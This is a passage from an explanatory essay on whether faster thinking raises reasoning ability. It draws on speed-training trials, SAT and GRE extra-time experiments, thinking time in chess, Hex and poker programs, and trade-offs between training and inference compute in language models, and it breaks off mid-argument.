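Unlike the nicotine experiment, this trial was large enough to detect the gain that the speed theory predicts. If speed and reasoning correlate at .3 and the correlation is entirely causal, a gain of 0.66 in speed should raise reasoning by about 0.20. The 99% confidence interval for speed training's effect on reasoning ran from −0.20 to 0.08, so a 0.20 gain is very unlikely. Reasoning training, which gave people practice at finding the pattern in a series, did improve reasoning but left speed unchanged.

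The training may not have made people faster in general, which weakens this evidence. Rebok and colleagues also measured everyday speed with a complex reaction-time test and timed tasks from daily life. Speed training had an effect of −0.05 on this measure, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16. People had become much quicker at one kind of visual task but no quicker at reacting or finding information. The trial is therefore good evidence that this kind of practice doesn't improve reasoning, but we can't infer much from it about whether a general increase in speed would.

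Wolinsky and colleagues found a broader gain in speed. They assigned 681 patients aged 50 and over to speed training or computerised crossword puzzles, a better comparison than no training because everyone spent time on a computer game. After a year, the speed-trained groups were ahead by 0.32 to 0.58 standard deviations on the visual test and by 0.20 to 0.35 on several other timed tests, such as matching symbols to digits. But the trial didn't test reasoning, so it can't show whether the gain in speed improved reasoning.

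There is a little evidence from younger people. *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia*, a plan for a clinical trial, summarises an earlier study of healthy adults with an average age of 21.6. Speed training made them faster on other speed tests but did not improve their working memory or fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

von Bastian, Reinhartz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Attentional Control Demands in Processing Speed Training*, designed a more direct test. They recruited 476 adults aged 18 to 85, of whom 388 completed the study, and measured reasoning before training, just after it and three months later. They planned to check whether people whose drift rate rose most also improved most on other tasks. Their 2024 abstract describes the design without giving results.

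Speed training may also lower the risk of dementia. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, linked 2,021 ACTIVE participants to their medical insurance records. Over 20 years, people who had speed training with boosters had a rate of dementia diagnosis about 25% lower than the control group's. Speed training without boosters made no difference.

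People could receive boosters only if they had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions, and these people may have been healthier or more conscientious than the control group. A fairer comparison is among people who qualified, since boosters were randomly assigned within that group. In that comparison, the rate of diagnosis was 19% lower with boosters, with a confidence interval from a 34% reduction to no reduction. If the benefit is real, speed training may protect an ageing brain without improving its reasoning.

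### Brain structure as a common cause

Schubert and colleagues suggest that some structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence. The quality of white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect brain regions, is a plausible candidate because it could affect both how fast signals travel and how well the regions work together.

Brain scans don't clearly support this explanation over the idea that speed causes intelligence. *Medial Frontal White and Gray Matter Contributions to General Intelligence* summarises a 2012 study in which Penke and colleagues scanned 420 people aged 71 to 73. Measures of white-matter quality accounted for 10% of the variation in general intelligence, but among people with the same processing speed, those with better white matter were no more intelligent. We would expect this if white matter affects speed and speed affects intelligence. If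 white matter also improved intelligence by another route, some of the link should have remained.

A much larger British sample gave a less clear result. *White matter, cognition and psychotic-like experiences in UK Biobank* found that people with better white matter reacted faster and had higher general ability, but speed explained only part of the link between white matter and ability.

The size of the correlations is also a problem for white matter as the only common cause. If it affected speed and intelligence separately, and nothing else connected them, then

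correlation of speed with intelligence = (correlation of white matter with speed) × (correlation of white matter with intelligence)

Accounting for 10% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about .32. Since no correlation exceeds 1, the correlation between speed and intelligence could be at most .32, but it was .53 in size among the 69-year-olds from the Glasgow area.

Brain structure could still be a common cause of speed and intelligence, because scans measure it imperfectly and may miss much of what matters, which would make its correlation with intelligence look too weak. A reaction-time test might even reflect that structure better than a scan does. If so, controlling for speed would remove the link between the scan and intelligence even if speed had no effect on intelligence.

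A larger nicotine experiment would not fully settle the question either. Nicotine acts on receptors and increases arousal, but it does not change the insulation of nerve fibres. It could make people respond sooner by making them more alert, without speeding up the steps of their thinking. Giving people extra time avoids this problem because it does not change their brains.

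## Extra time on the SAT and slow answers to hard puzzles

Thinking faster has the same effect as having more time, so giving students extra time shows how they would do if they thought faster. The largest experiments of this kind used the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Around 2000 it had a verbal half and a mathematics half, each scored from 200 to 800.

### The experiment of October 2000

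In 2000, every SAT form included one section that did not count towards the score. Students didn't know which section it was, so they had good reason to work hard on all of them. According to Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, the statistician Howard Wainer and colleagues split a random sample of about 100,000 people who took the exam that October into ten groups. Each group had a different version of the uncounted section, and some versions had fewer questions but the same time limit.

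Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003) also reported results from two national sittings in *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*. They cut a 30-minute verbal section from 35 questions to 27 or 23, and a mathematics section from 25 questions to 20 or 17. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions that the long and short versions shared.

With 17 mathematics questions instead of 25, a student has 106 seconds for each question instead of 72, which is 47% more. A student who read, thought and wrote 47% faster would fit the same work into the usual 72 seconds. (Science News describes the sections as 14%, 25% and 47% shorter, but these figures fit the increase in time per question. Removing 8 of 25 questions makes a section 32% shorter.)

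Removing questions, unlike lengthening the exam, gives students more time per question without making them concentrate for longer. Extra time doesn't stop memory from fading, but this matters little here because students can write down their working.

### How much the time was worth

Bridgeman and colleagues found that extra time raised scores by less than 10 points in the verbal section and less than 30 in mathematics. *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?* (Bridgeman, 2012) puts the average gain in mathematics at about 20 points, or roughly two more correct answers on a 60-question test. High scorers benefited more, and Wainer's team expected them to gain almost 35 points in mathematics with 50% more time. Students who scored 400 or below gained nothing.

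The national standard deviation in SAT mathematics was 110 points, so the average gain was

20 / 110 = 0.18 standard deviations

That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. For high scorers, 35 points is about 0.32 standard deviations.

The difference between the subjects makes sense if extra time helps mainly with problems solved in steps that build on one another. Many verbal questions asked students to complete a sentence or an analogy, and a student who doesn't know a key word usually won't work out its meaning in another 30 seconds. Extra time helps more often on a mathematics problem, because each step makes the next one possible.

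These gains are far smaller than the correlation between reaction time and intelligence would suggest if speed were its cause. Having 47% more time is equivalent to completing every step in 32% less time. Among the 50-year-olds in Der and Deary's Glasgow samples, a 32% cut in reaction time is about 200 milliseconds, or 2.1 standard deviations. If their correlation of −.47 were entirely causal, ability should rise by

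0.47 × 2.1 ≈ 1 standard deviation

On the SAT mathematics scale that would be about 110 points, more than five times the observed average gain.

The comparison is rough, since the SAT is an imperfect measure of general ability and the test-takers were much younger. It also covers only how fast students work during the exam. Someone who had thought faster since childhood might have learned more mathematics by age 17, and extra time on the exam can't reproduce that.

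### Why the weakest students gained nothing

The hardest questions usually came near the end of a section, and Bridgeman explains that weak students tended to run out of time before reaching them. With extra time, these students attempted the hard questions and got most of them wrong. In two of the four mathematics sections, extra time lowered the scores of students at 400 or below.

Scores could fall because the SAT had a penalty for wrong answers. On a question with five options, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point. Blind guessing therefore gained nothing on average:

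(1/5 × 1) − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0

Extra attempts could lower the average score only if students chose the right option less than a fifth of the time. If they were right 10% of the time, they would lose an eighth of a point per attempt on average. Accuracy can be this low when a wrong option matches a common mistake, because students who make the mistake will see their result among the options. In the diffusion model, such a student has a negative drift rate on that question, and thinking for longer makes the wrong answer more likely. Scores dropped in only two of four sections, which could also be chance, so the safer finding is that scores did not rise.

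If the benefit of time grows with ability, speed amplifies problem-solving skill more than it replaces it, and a general increase in speed widens the gap between weak and strong thinkers. Suppose one student scores 400 in mathematics and another 700. With 50% more time, the first stays at 400 and the second rises to about 735.

The result also suggests that few of the low scorers were slow students with a good grasp of mathematics. Such a student could score 400 by running out of time, but if many of the low scorers had been like this, their average would have risen when the time pressure eased.

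### Was there anything left to gain?

Perhaps weak students had already earned every mark they could, and so could not show a benefit on the test. In *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT® Test Performance*, Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005) provide figures that help check this. They randomly assigned 1,929 high-school students to different time limits and used scores from an earlier practice exam to divide those without a disability into three ability groups.

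The low group averaged 15.2 points out of 50 on two mathematics sections at the standard time. With 50% more time, a different set of students from the low group averaged 14.9. They could have gained about 35 more points, so the maximum score can't explain the lack of improvement. The low group also didn't give up early. Among students who could divide their extra time as they liked, those in the low group spent about 37 minutes on the first mathematics section, compared with 34 for those in the high group.

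These students could have attempted the questions they left unanswered, but the questions seem to have been too hard for them. This is consistent with a ceiling on their scores, though the experiment can't show that the ceiling is permanent. The 40 students in the low group who had double time averaged 17.1, equivalent to a gain of about 20 SAT points. With so few students, the difference could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from much more time.

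The middle group gained the most in this experiment, so gains did not rise steadily with ability. Its score rose by 4.2 points, equivalent to about 43 SAT points, and this was the only statistically significant gain within an ability group. Strong students may have had less to gain because they could already answer most of the questions. This explanation is less plausible for a small gain among weak students, who had more marks left to gain.

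Double time was no better than 50% more time. Students with double time had 180 minutes for three sections but used only 109, or about 36 minutes per section. Those with 50% more time and no separate section limits used about 33 minutes per section. Most students stopped well before the limit, so thinking faster would probably have let them finish sooner without raising their scores much.

The students were volunteers, and colleges never saw their results. Mandinach and colleagues offered ten $250 prizes to encourage effort and excluded students who admitted to little effort or did far worse than their earlier scores predicted. Even so, students might persist longer in an exam that affects their future. The October 2000 experiment does not have this problem, and its low scorers showed no benefit either.

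### Evidence that points the other way

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use to select graduate students, showed a different pattern. Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline (2003), in *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores*, had 15,948 people take an extra verbal or quantitative test with either the standard time or 50% more. Extra time added about seven points to each score, again on a scale from 200 to 800. The standard deviation was about 120 points (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014, *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*), so the gain was only about 0.06 standard deviations. On the quantitative test, it was lower-ability test takers who scored slightly higher with more time.

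| Test and group | Extra time per question | Gain in points | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics, average | up to 47% | about 20 | 0.18 |
| SAT mathematics, high scorers | 50% | almost 35 | 0.32 |
| SAT mathematics, volunteers of middle ability | 50% | 43 | 0.39 |
| SAT mathematics, volunteers of low ability | 50% | −3 | −0.03 |
| GRE quantitative, average | 50% | 7 | 0.06 |
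| GRE verbal, average | 50% | 7 | 0.06 |

One possible reason for the difference is that the GRE was an adaptive test at the time. A computer chose harder questions for people who were doing well and easier ones for those who weren't. Weak test-takers therefore spent more of their time on questions they had a chance of answering correctly, where more time could help. On the SAT, with extra time they reached the hardest questions in the section.

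*Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores* reports that higher-ability people on the GRE typically received questions that took longer, and had to guess more as time ran out. That should have made extra time more valuable to them, which is a problem for this explanation. The adaptive format may have both increased and reduced the benefit of extra time, and the small gains for lower-ability people suggest only that weak performers can sometimes use more time.

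Results from other exams are just as mixed. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), published by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reviewed 37 studies, 32 of them American. Most reported some benefit from extra time, and students with disabilities more often gained more than other students. The usual explanation is that students without disabilities were already working close to their best within the standard time.

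For example, the review describes a study in which 44 university students with learning disabilities and 44 without took an algebra test twice, once with a 12-minute limit and once with unlimited time. With unlimited time, the students with disabilities scored about as well as the others did in 12 minutes, while the others improved little. The students with disabilities seem to have known the algebra but needed longer to use it. Practice may explain part of their gain, which was large when they took the timed version first and small when they took it second.

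A study of nine- to eleven-year-olds found both patterns in the same children. Extra time helped children without learning disabilities more than those with them on calculation and mathematical concepts, but the reverse was true on problem-solving. The researchers argued that many of the children with disabilities didn't know how to do the calculations, but that slow reading and writing held them back on the longer problems.

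Cuff and colleagues conclude that extra time can make up for slow work but not for missing knowledge. If so, how much extra time helps depends less on a student's ability than on what stops them from answering. Extra time should help stronger students more, as it does on the SAT, when weaker students lack the methods they need, but should help weaker students more when they have the methods and read or write slowly.

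### Slow answers to hard puzzles

These experiments all set a time limit and then relaxed it. Without a limit, people choose how long to think, so researchers can test whether able people finish hard problems sooner. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) examined this in 1,176 American adults who had solved up to 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty. Each puzzle required them to work out the hidden rules behind a figure.

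People with higher general ability were faster on simple tests of processing speed, as in earlier research. But they took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles. The number of puzzles a person solved correlated .72 with the median time they spent on correct answers.

Much of that correlation could come from the order of the puzzles. Anyone who gave five wrong answers in a row had to stop, so people who did well saw more of the hard puzzles, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. People with higher ability were faster to answer the first eight puzzles correctly and slower on the remaining sixteen. Because each comparison was within a single puzzle, the difficulty of the later puzzles can't by itself explain the reversal.

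Schirner and colleagues argue that this challenges the idea that intelligence comes from a faster brain. But a person's time on a puzzle depends on both the number of steps and the speed of each one:

time = number of steps / steps per second

Someone who completes each step 10% faster but takes 50% more steps will need 1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 1.36 times as long. The longer times are therefore consistent with a faster brain that does more work before answering. They also show that speed on easy tasks does not determine how soon a person finishes a hard one.

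Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 participants' brains to explore why some people take longer. In the simulations, stronger synchrony between brain areas made a decision circuit gather evidence for longer and make fewer mistakes. This resembles moving the thresholds further apart in the diffusion model. The link to real behaviour was weak, with a correlation of .13 between people's solution times and how closely activity in their brain areas rose and fell together. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms could fit the same data.

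### Could lucky guesses explain the reversal?

The comparison of times includes only correct answers, some of which are guesses. Weaker solvers are more likely to guess on hard puzzles, and guessing is quick, so their correct answers could look fast even if they never solve a hard puzzle quickly.

Suppose 100 able people and 100 weaker people attempt a hard puzzle with five options. Able people who solve it take 40 seconds, and weaker people who solve it take 60. Everyone else guesses after 10 seconds, and a fifth of the guesses are right.

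| Group | Solve it | Guess correctly | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 60 | 8 | 36 seconds |
| Weaker | 10 | 18 | 28 seconds |

The able people are faster whenever they solve the puzzle rather than guess, yet their correct answers are slower on average. On an easy puzzle, which nearly everyone solves, their correct answers would be faster on average. Guessing could therefore produce both parts of Schirner and colleagues' result.

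The rule about five wrong answers removes many guessers but not all of them. With five options, someone who guesses blindly from puzzle 10 onwards has about a 19% chance of reaching puzzle 24. The quick answers of these lucky guessers still enter the comparison. A better check would be whether the reversal remains after removing answers too quick to be real solutions, or whether weaker solvers' times on correct answers fall into a fast cluster and a slow one.

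Even if guessing explains the reversal, the able people in this example still spend longer on the puzzle, averaging 28 seconds compared with 15 for the weaker group. They keep working because they are making progress, while most of the weaker group stops for lack of it.

### How a time limit changes a reasoning test

A time limit can change who scores higher on a test of this kind. Suppose one person solves 20 puzzles at an average of 30 seconds each, and another solves 15 at 15 seconds each. Without a limit, the first person wins 20 to 15. With a five-minute limit, the first has time for about 10 puzzles, while the second finishes all 15 in under four minutes. The untimed score reflects how difficult a puzzle each person can solve, while the timed score also depends on how quickly they work.

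The time limit on an adaptive test can give people of equal ability different scores. *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores* reports that people who received an unusually large share of time-consuming questions appeared to score lower than equally able people who received quicker ones. Wainer's team likewise concluded that mathematics scores earned with extra time do not mean the same thing as those earned under the standard limit.

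## Thinking time and skill in chess, Hex and poker

Speed and skill are easier to compare in board games than in reasoning tests, because players who think for different lengths of time can play each other. Researchers can then use one rating scale to measure the effects of both extra time and greater skill.

### Elo ratings

Chess uses a scale invented by the Hungarian-born physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger one will take, with a draw counting as half a point:

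expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the stronger player's lead. A player must reach 2,500 at least once to become a grandmaster, and Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, was at 2,856 in December 2021. Against an opponent rated 2,500, Carlsen's lead was 356 points, which gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−356/400)) = 0.89

or 89 points from 100 games.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of the points |
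|---|---|
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Only differences between ratings have a meaning, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction.

### Fast and slow chess between people

In blitz chess, a player has about five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. That leaves little time to work through moves and replies, so players rely more on recognising familiar patterns. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared blitz results with ordinary ratings in three samples of tournaments. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of .9.

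Burns took this as evidence that fast processes such as recognition explain most differences in skill. But someone who calculates quickly would also do well in both kinds of chess. The correlation also doesn't show how much worse people play in blitz. If everyone lost exactly 300 points of strength in blitz, the correlation would be perfect.

Burns also found that blitz narrows the gaps between players, though less so among stronger ones. More time therefore tends to widen the gaps, much as extra time on the SAT helped high scorers but not the weakest.

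Chabris and Hearst (2003) measured the loss of quality directly. They compared classical games between top grandmasters, with about three minutes per move, with rapid games between the same players at six Monaco tournaments, with less than 30 seconds per move. They counted a move as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* gives their figures as 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones. At those rates, a grandmaster who makes 40 moves a game blunders about once in five classical games and once in fewer than four rapid games.

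Chabris and Hearst called this loss substantial and concluded that calculating ahead matters more than earlier theories had allowed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that if calculation were the key to skill, cutting thinking time to a sixth should have raised blunders by much more than 36%. He added that nobody could judge whether 36% was large without knowing how often weaker players blunder. Without that figure, the study's extra blunders can't be converted into rating points. Counting blunders also misses the small errors that, in Gobet's view, decide more games at this level.

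An earlier study by Gobet and Herbert Simon, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, did use rating points. They examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once and so had far less time for each move. They concluded that his rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments. With four more matches added, his median performance was 2,682, well above the level required of a grandmaster. His results varied widely, with the middle half of the matches spanning about 200 points.

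Players can also learn to cope with less time. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the Monaco rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in 1993–1998 and 5.84 in 2002–2007. That drop is about three quarters of the difference Chabris and Hearst found between rapid and classical games. Jeremic and colleagues suggest that players adapted after the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games in 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, so some of the improvement may come from greater overall skill rather than practice at speed.

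### Why grandmasters' slow moves are worse

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, seem to contradict all this. They studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games between players rated at least 2,500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart, and used the chess program Stockfish 14 to find the best move in each position. Comparing moves by the same player in the same game, they found that each extra minute of thought went with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move.

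The players chose how long to think, and they thought longer in hard positions. Suppose a grandmaster spends one minute on each easy position and finds the best move 90% of the time. In hard positions, the grandmaster would find it 20% of the time after one minute and 40% after five, and so spends five. The grandmaster then finds the best move less often on slow moves than on quick ones (40% against 90%), even though the extra four minutes double the chance of finding it in a hard position.

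Sunde and colleagues tried to account for difficulty by adjusting for the number of positions Stockfish had to examine and for how far the best move stood out from the second best. The drop shrank to 1.6 points per minute. However, a position that is easy for a computer can still be hard for a person, and how hard it is can also depend on how familiar it is to the player. In the diffusion model, this means the drift rate varies from position to position, and decisions with a high drift rate are both quick and accurate.

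The same data contain some evidence that time helps. Among moves that took equally long, players with ten more minutes left on the clock were 0.6 percentage points more likely to choose the best move. The study therefore doesn't conflict with Chabris and Hearst's result, since a stricter time limit can make play worse even if a player's quickest moves are usually the best ones.

In another large study, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) tried to predict when chess players make mistakes. According to Collins, in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, the difficulty of a position, measured by the share of available moves that were blunders, could predict the risk of error better than the player's skill or the time available.

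### How chess programs search

A chess program can play the same position with any amount of time, so testers can measure the effect of time without this problem. Most programs combine a tree search with an evaluation function. The search generates the legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then the replies to those. At some depth it stops, and the evaluation function scores each final position in pawns. Older functions add up features such as the pieces left on the board, the safety of the king and the freedom of the pieces to move. Stockfish 14 instead uses a neural network trained on a large collection of positions.

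The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the best move for itself. Suppose move A allows two replies, one that leaves the program 3 pawns ahead and one that leaves it 1 pawn behind. Move B also allows two replies, which leave the program 1 pawn and 0.5 pawns ahead. The opponent would choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −1, B is worth 0.5, and the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, without checking the other one. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a lot of computation and never changes the choice of move.

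Search and evaluation can partly replace each other. A program would need to look only one move ahead if it evaluated every position perfectly, and it would need no evaluation if it could search every line to the end of the game. Real programs are in between, and a faster computer lets a program with a poor evaluation function make up for it by searching deeper.

Search time grows exponentially with depth. With 30 legal moves in every position, a plain search takes 30 times as long for each extra ply, which is one move by one side. Good programs reduce this by ignoring most moves early. *Useful data*, a collection of tests by Stockfish's developers, reports that Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 plies from the starting position. That ratio overstates the improvement, because Stockfish 17 skips more moves and so searches each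 ply less thoroughly. But choosing which lines to search is a gain in quality, and it accounts for much of these programs' improvement.

### What each doubling of thinking time gains

In *Doubling of time control*, the forum user fastgm had the program Komodo 9.3 play matches of 3,000 games against itself, giving one side twice as much time as the other. In the first match, the two sides had 10 and 20 seconds per game, plus a small amount for every move. Each later match doubled these times.

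| Seconds per game | Elo gain | Expected share for the side with more time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 144 | 70% |
| 20 to 40 | 133 | 68% |
| 40 to 80 | 112 | 66% |
| 80 to 160 | 101 | 64% |
| 160 to 320 | 93 | 63% |
| 320 to 640 | 73 | 60% |
| 640 to 1,280 | 59 | 58% |
| 1,280 to 2,560 | 51 | 57% |

The gains from doubling the thinking time shrink steadily, and the last doubling added about a third as much as the first. In that last match, fastgm found that doubling the time still deepened the average search from 28.0 to 29.9 plies. The extra depth was less likely to change the result than in earlier matches.

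Part of the decline comes from how Elo counts draws. In one test in *Useful data*, Stockfish played 1,000 games against a copy of itself with eight times as much time. The copy won 561, lost 5 and drew 434. The draws limited its lead to 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling of time. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so once both sides rarely make mistakes, extra thinking can't win every game. At long time limits, the moves can therefore improve with only a small gain in Elo.

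The developers also tested whether extra processors could replace extra time. One thread gained 218 points when given eight times as long, or about 73 points per doubling. Eight threads working together gained 179 points over one thread, about the same as giving one thread 5.5 times as long. Different branches of a search tree are partly independent, so extra processors can replace serial speed much more effectively in chess than in a protein-folding simulation.

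### New programs on slow computers

Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran the chess program Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program from 2006, on a desktop computer that he measured to be about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games, drew two and lost none. Silver was testing a claim by two strong players that chess programs had improved only because computers had become faster.

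The match had only six games, and if wins, draws and losses had been equally likely, Komodo would still have scored at least five points about 4% of the time. Silver also worked for ChessBase, which sells Komodo. The match makes it likely that eight years of better programming improved play more than a 50-fold gain in speed, but it doesn't show how much more.

Longer matches give more exact exchange rates. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well in games of 30 seconds or less. Over the same eight years, good home processors became only about eight times as fast at this task. That speedup would have closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on whether the gap is measured from Stockfish's matches against its own earlier versions, which exaggerate differences,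 or from a list that includes many programs. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, also played a 2021 Stockfish on a modern machine. It lost all 1,000 games, so the experiment couldn't estimate the gap between them.

How much extra time a weaker program needs to match a stronger one also depends on how long the games are. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and 16 times as much in one-minute games. The figure of 16 seems to be an extrapolation, because the listed one-minute matches stop at eight times as much time, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead. The weaker program needs a larger multiple in longer games because each doubling of time helps less when both sides already have plenty.

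*Measuring hardware overhang* simulated slowing down a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, by limiting how many positions it could examine. It estimated that on an ordinary home computer from 1994, the program would have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. The simulation didn't reduce the memory to what a 1994 machine had, so it probably overstates the program's strength somewhat.

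### Training and search in Hex

Programmers improved Stockfish over many years and in many ways, so no single number measures the effort behind its quality. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured quality by the computation used in training. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, and a larger board makes the game harder.

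Jones's programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network guides a tree search. For each position, the network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and the search concentrates on those moves. During training, the program plays against itself. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network towards them, which improves later searches.

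He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions along the way, and had them play one another. He anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Each one-cell increase in board width multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

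Jones then took networks trained for the 9×9 board and let each search between 1 and 512 positions before moving. Ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search. If the relation is smooth, a network with *k* times less training needs

15^(log₁₀ *k*)

times as much search to play equally well. That is 2.3 times as much search for half the training, and 225 times as much for a hundredth of it. Combining the two results, doubling the search is worth about 128 Elo points, close to Komodo's gain in its fastest games.

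These rates hold only over the range in which both training and search still help. Each network's rating levelled off as its search grew, so a badly trained network could not reach perfect play by searching more within the range Jones tested. Once a network needs to examine only one position, more training cannot reduce its search any further.

Even when training and search trade off almost equally, one can be a much better use of compute than the other, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose training takes as much compute as the search for a million moves. Ten times as much training adds the compute of nine million moves and cuts the search on each move by 14/15, so it lowers total compute only after about 9.6 million moves. A program that will play only a few games should get more search time per move instead.

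Jones noticed that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. He suggested that playing Hex might amount to picking the best strategy from a pool, but called the resemblance serendipity on the evidence he had. The resemblance is also only approximate, since a player with ten times as much computation would win the random-number game 91% of the time, while a 500-point lead gives a 95% chance of winning.

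*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago similar to those in Hex.

### Twenty seconds of search in poker

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a far larger exchange rate for poker in a 2024 talk at the TED AI conference. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Brown and Tuomas Sandholm had built Libratus, which beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in January 2017.

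Poker needs a different kind of search because the opponent's cards are hidden. The value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent might hold and how they would play each one. Libratus worked out a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, treating similar hands as identical. Late in a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in.

Brown's figure is so large partly because models improved slowly as they grew. If each tenfold increase in size cut a program's errors by 13%, halving the errors would take five such increases, making the program 100,000 times as large. Nobody had trained a model that large, so the comparison presumably extends a trend from smaller ones. It also compares a multiple of size with a number of seconds. If the program had previously answered in a thousandth of a second, 20 seconds would be 20,000 times as long. Jones counted computation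 on both sides, so his much smaller figure is the better guide to how much computation search requires. Brown used poker to argue for giving language models more time to think, and researchers have since looked for a similar trade-off in those models.

### Why games favour speed

The rules of a game are known exactly, so a deeper search reaches positions that could occur. If a program's model of the game were right about each ply only 99% of the time, it would get a 30-ply line entirely right just 74% of the time (0.99^30), and searching further would add more mistakes. A person planning a business or an experiment faces this kind of error at every step.

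Trying a move in a simulation also takes almost no time. A chess program can examine millions of positions without waiting for anyone, so the share of its work that runs faster on a faster computer (*p* in Amdahl's law) is close to 1.

Finally, the rules of these games determine who won. A search that reaches checkmate gives the exact value of that line, however poor its evaluation function is, and AlphaZero can learn from millions of its own games without a human judge. Many useful questions have no such test, and a faster thinker who can't recognise a good answer may produce more answers without choosing better ones.

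Even with these advantages, people can't use time the way programs do. Gobet argues that computers can make up for missing knowledge by searching enormous numbers of positions, while humans have to rely on recognising what matters. He cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied how strong players choose their moves. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

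## A cheaper language model with more attempts against a stronger one answering once

In 2024, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind measured how far extra computation during answering can make up for a smaller language model.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters on high-school competition math problems. The larger model answered once, while the smaller one either revised its answer several times or searched through possible solutions using a verifier, a model that scores each step.

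To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total computation, including training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token the model reads, and answering takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. A model *M* times larger therefore costs *M* times as much at both stages. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the difference on its answers. If the model will write *R* tokens for every token it read in training, each answer can use

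*M* + 3(*M* − 1) / *R*

times as much computation as before. Snell and colleagues tried three values of *R*. With *M* = 14, the small model gets about 258 times as much computation per answer when *R* is 0.16, 63 times as much when it is 0.79, and only 16 times as much when it is 22. The more people use a model, the less each answer gains from the savings on training.

They sorted the questions into five groups by how often the small model had solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the easy and medium questions, the small model with extra computation often beat the larger one. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little because the small model, like Ben in the earlier example, had almost no chance of solving them. The larger model did better on those questions, and it also tended to win when *R* was high.

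The comparison somewhat favors the small model. The model used the best method for each difficulty group, but Snell and colleagues didn't count the 2,048 attempts needed to determine each question's group.

### Do the two kinds of computation multiply?

In a 2023 article for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson proposed a more general way to trade training against inference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, describe their hypothesis as multiplication, so that performance depends on

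training compute × inference compute

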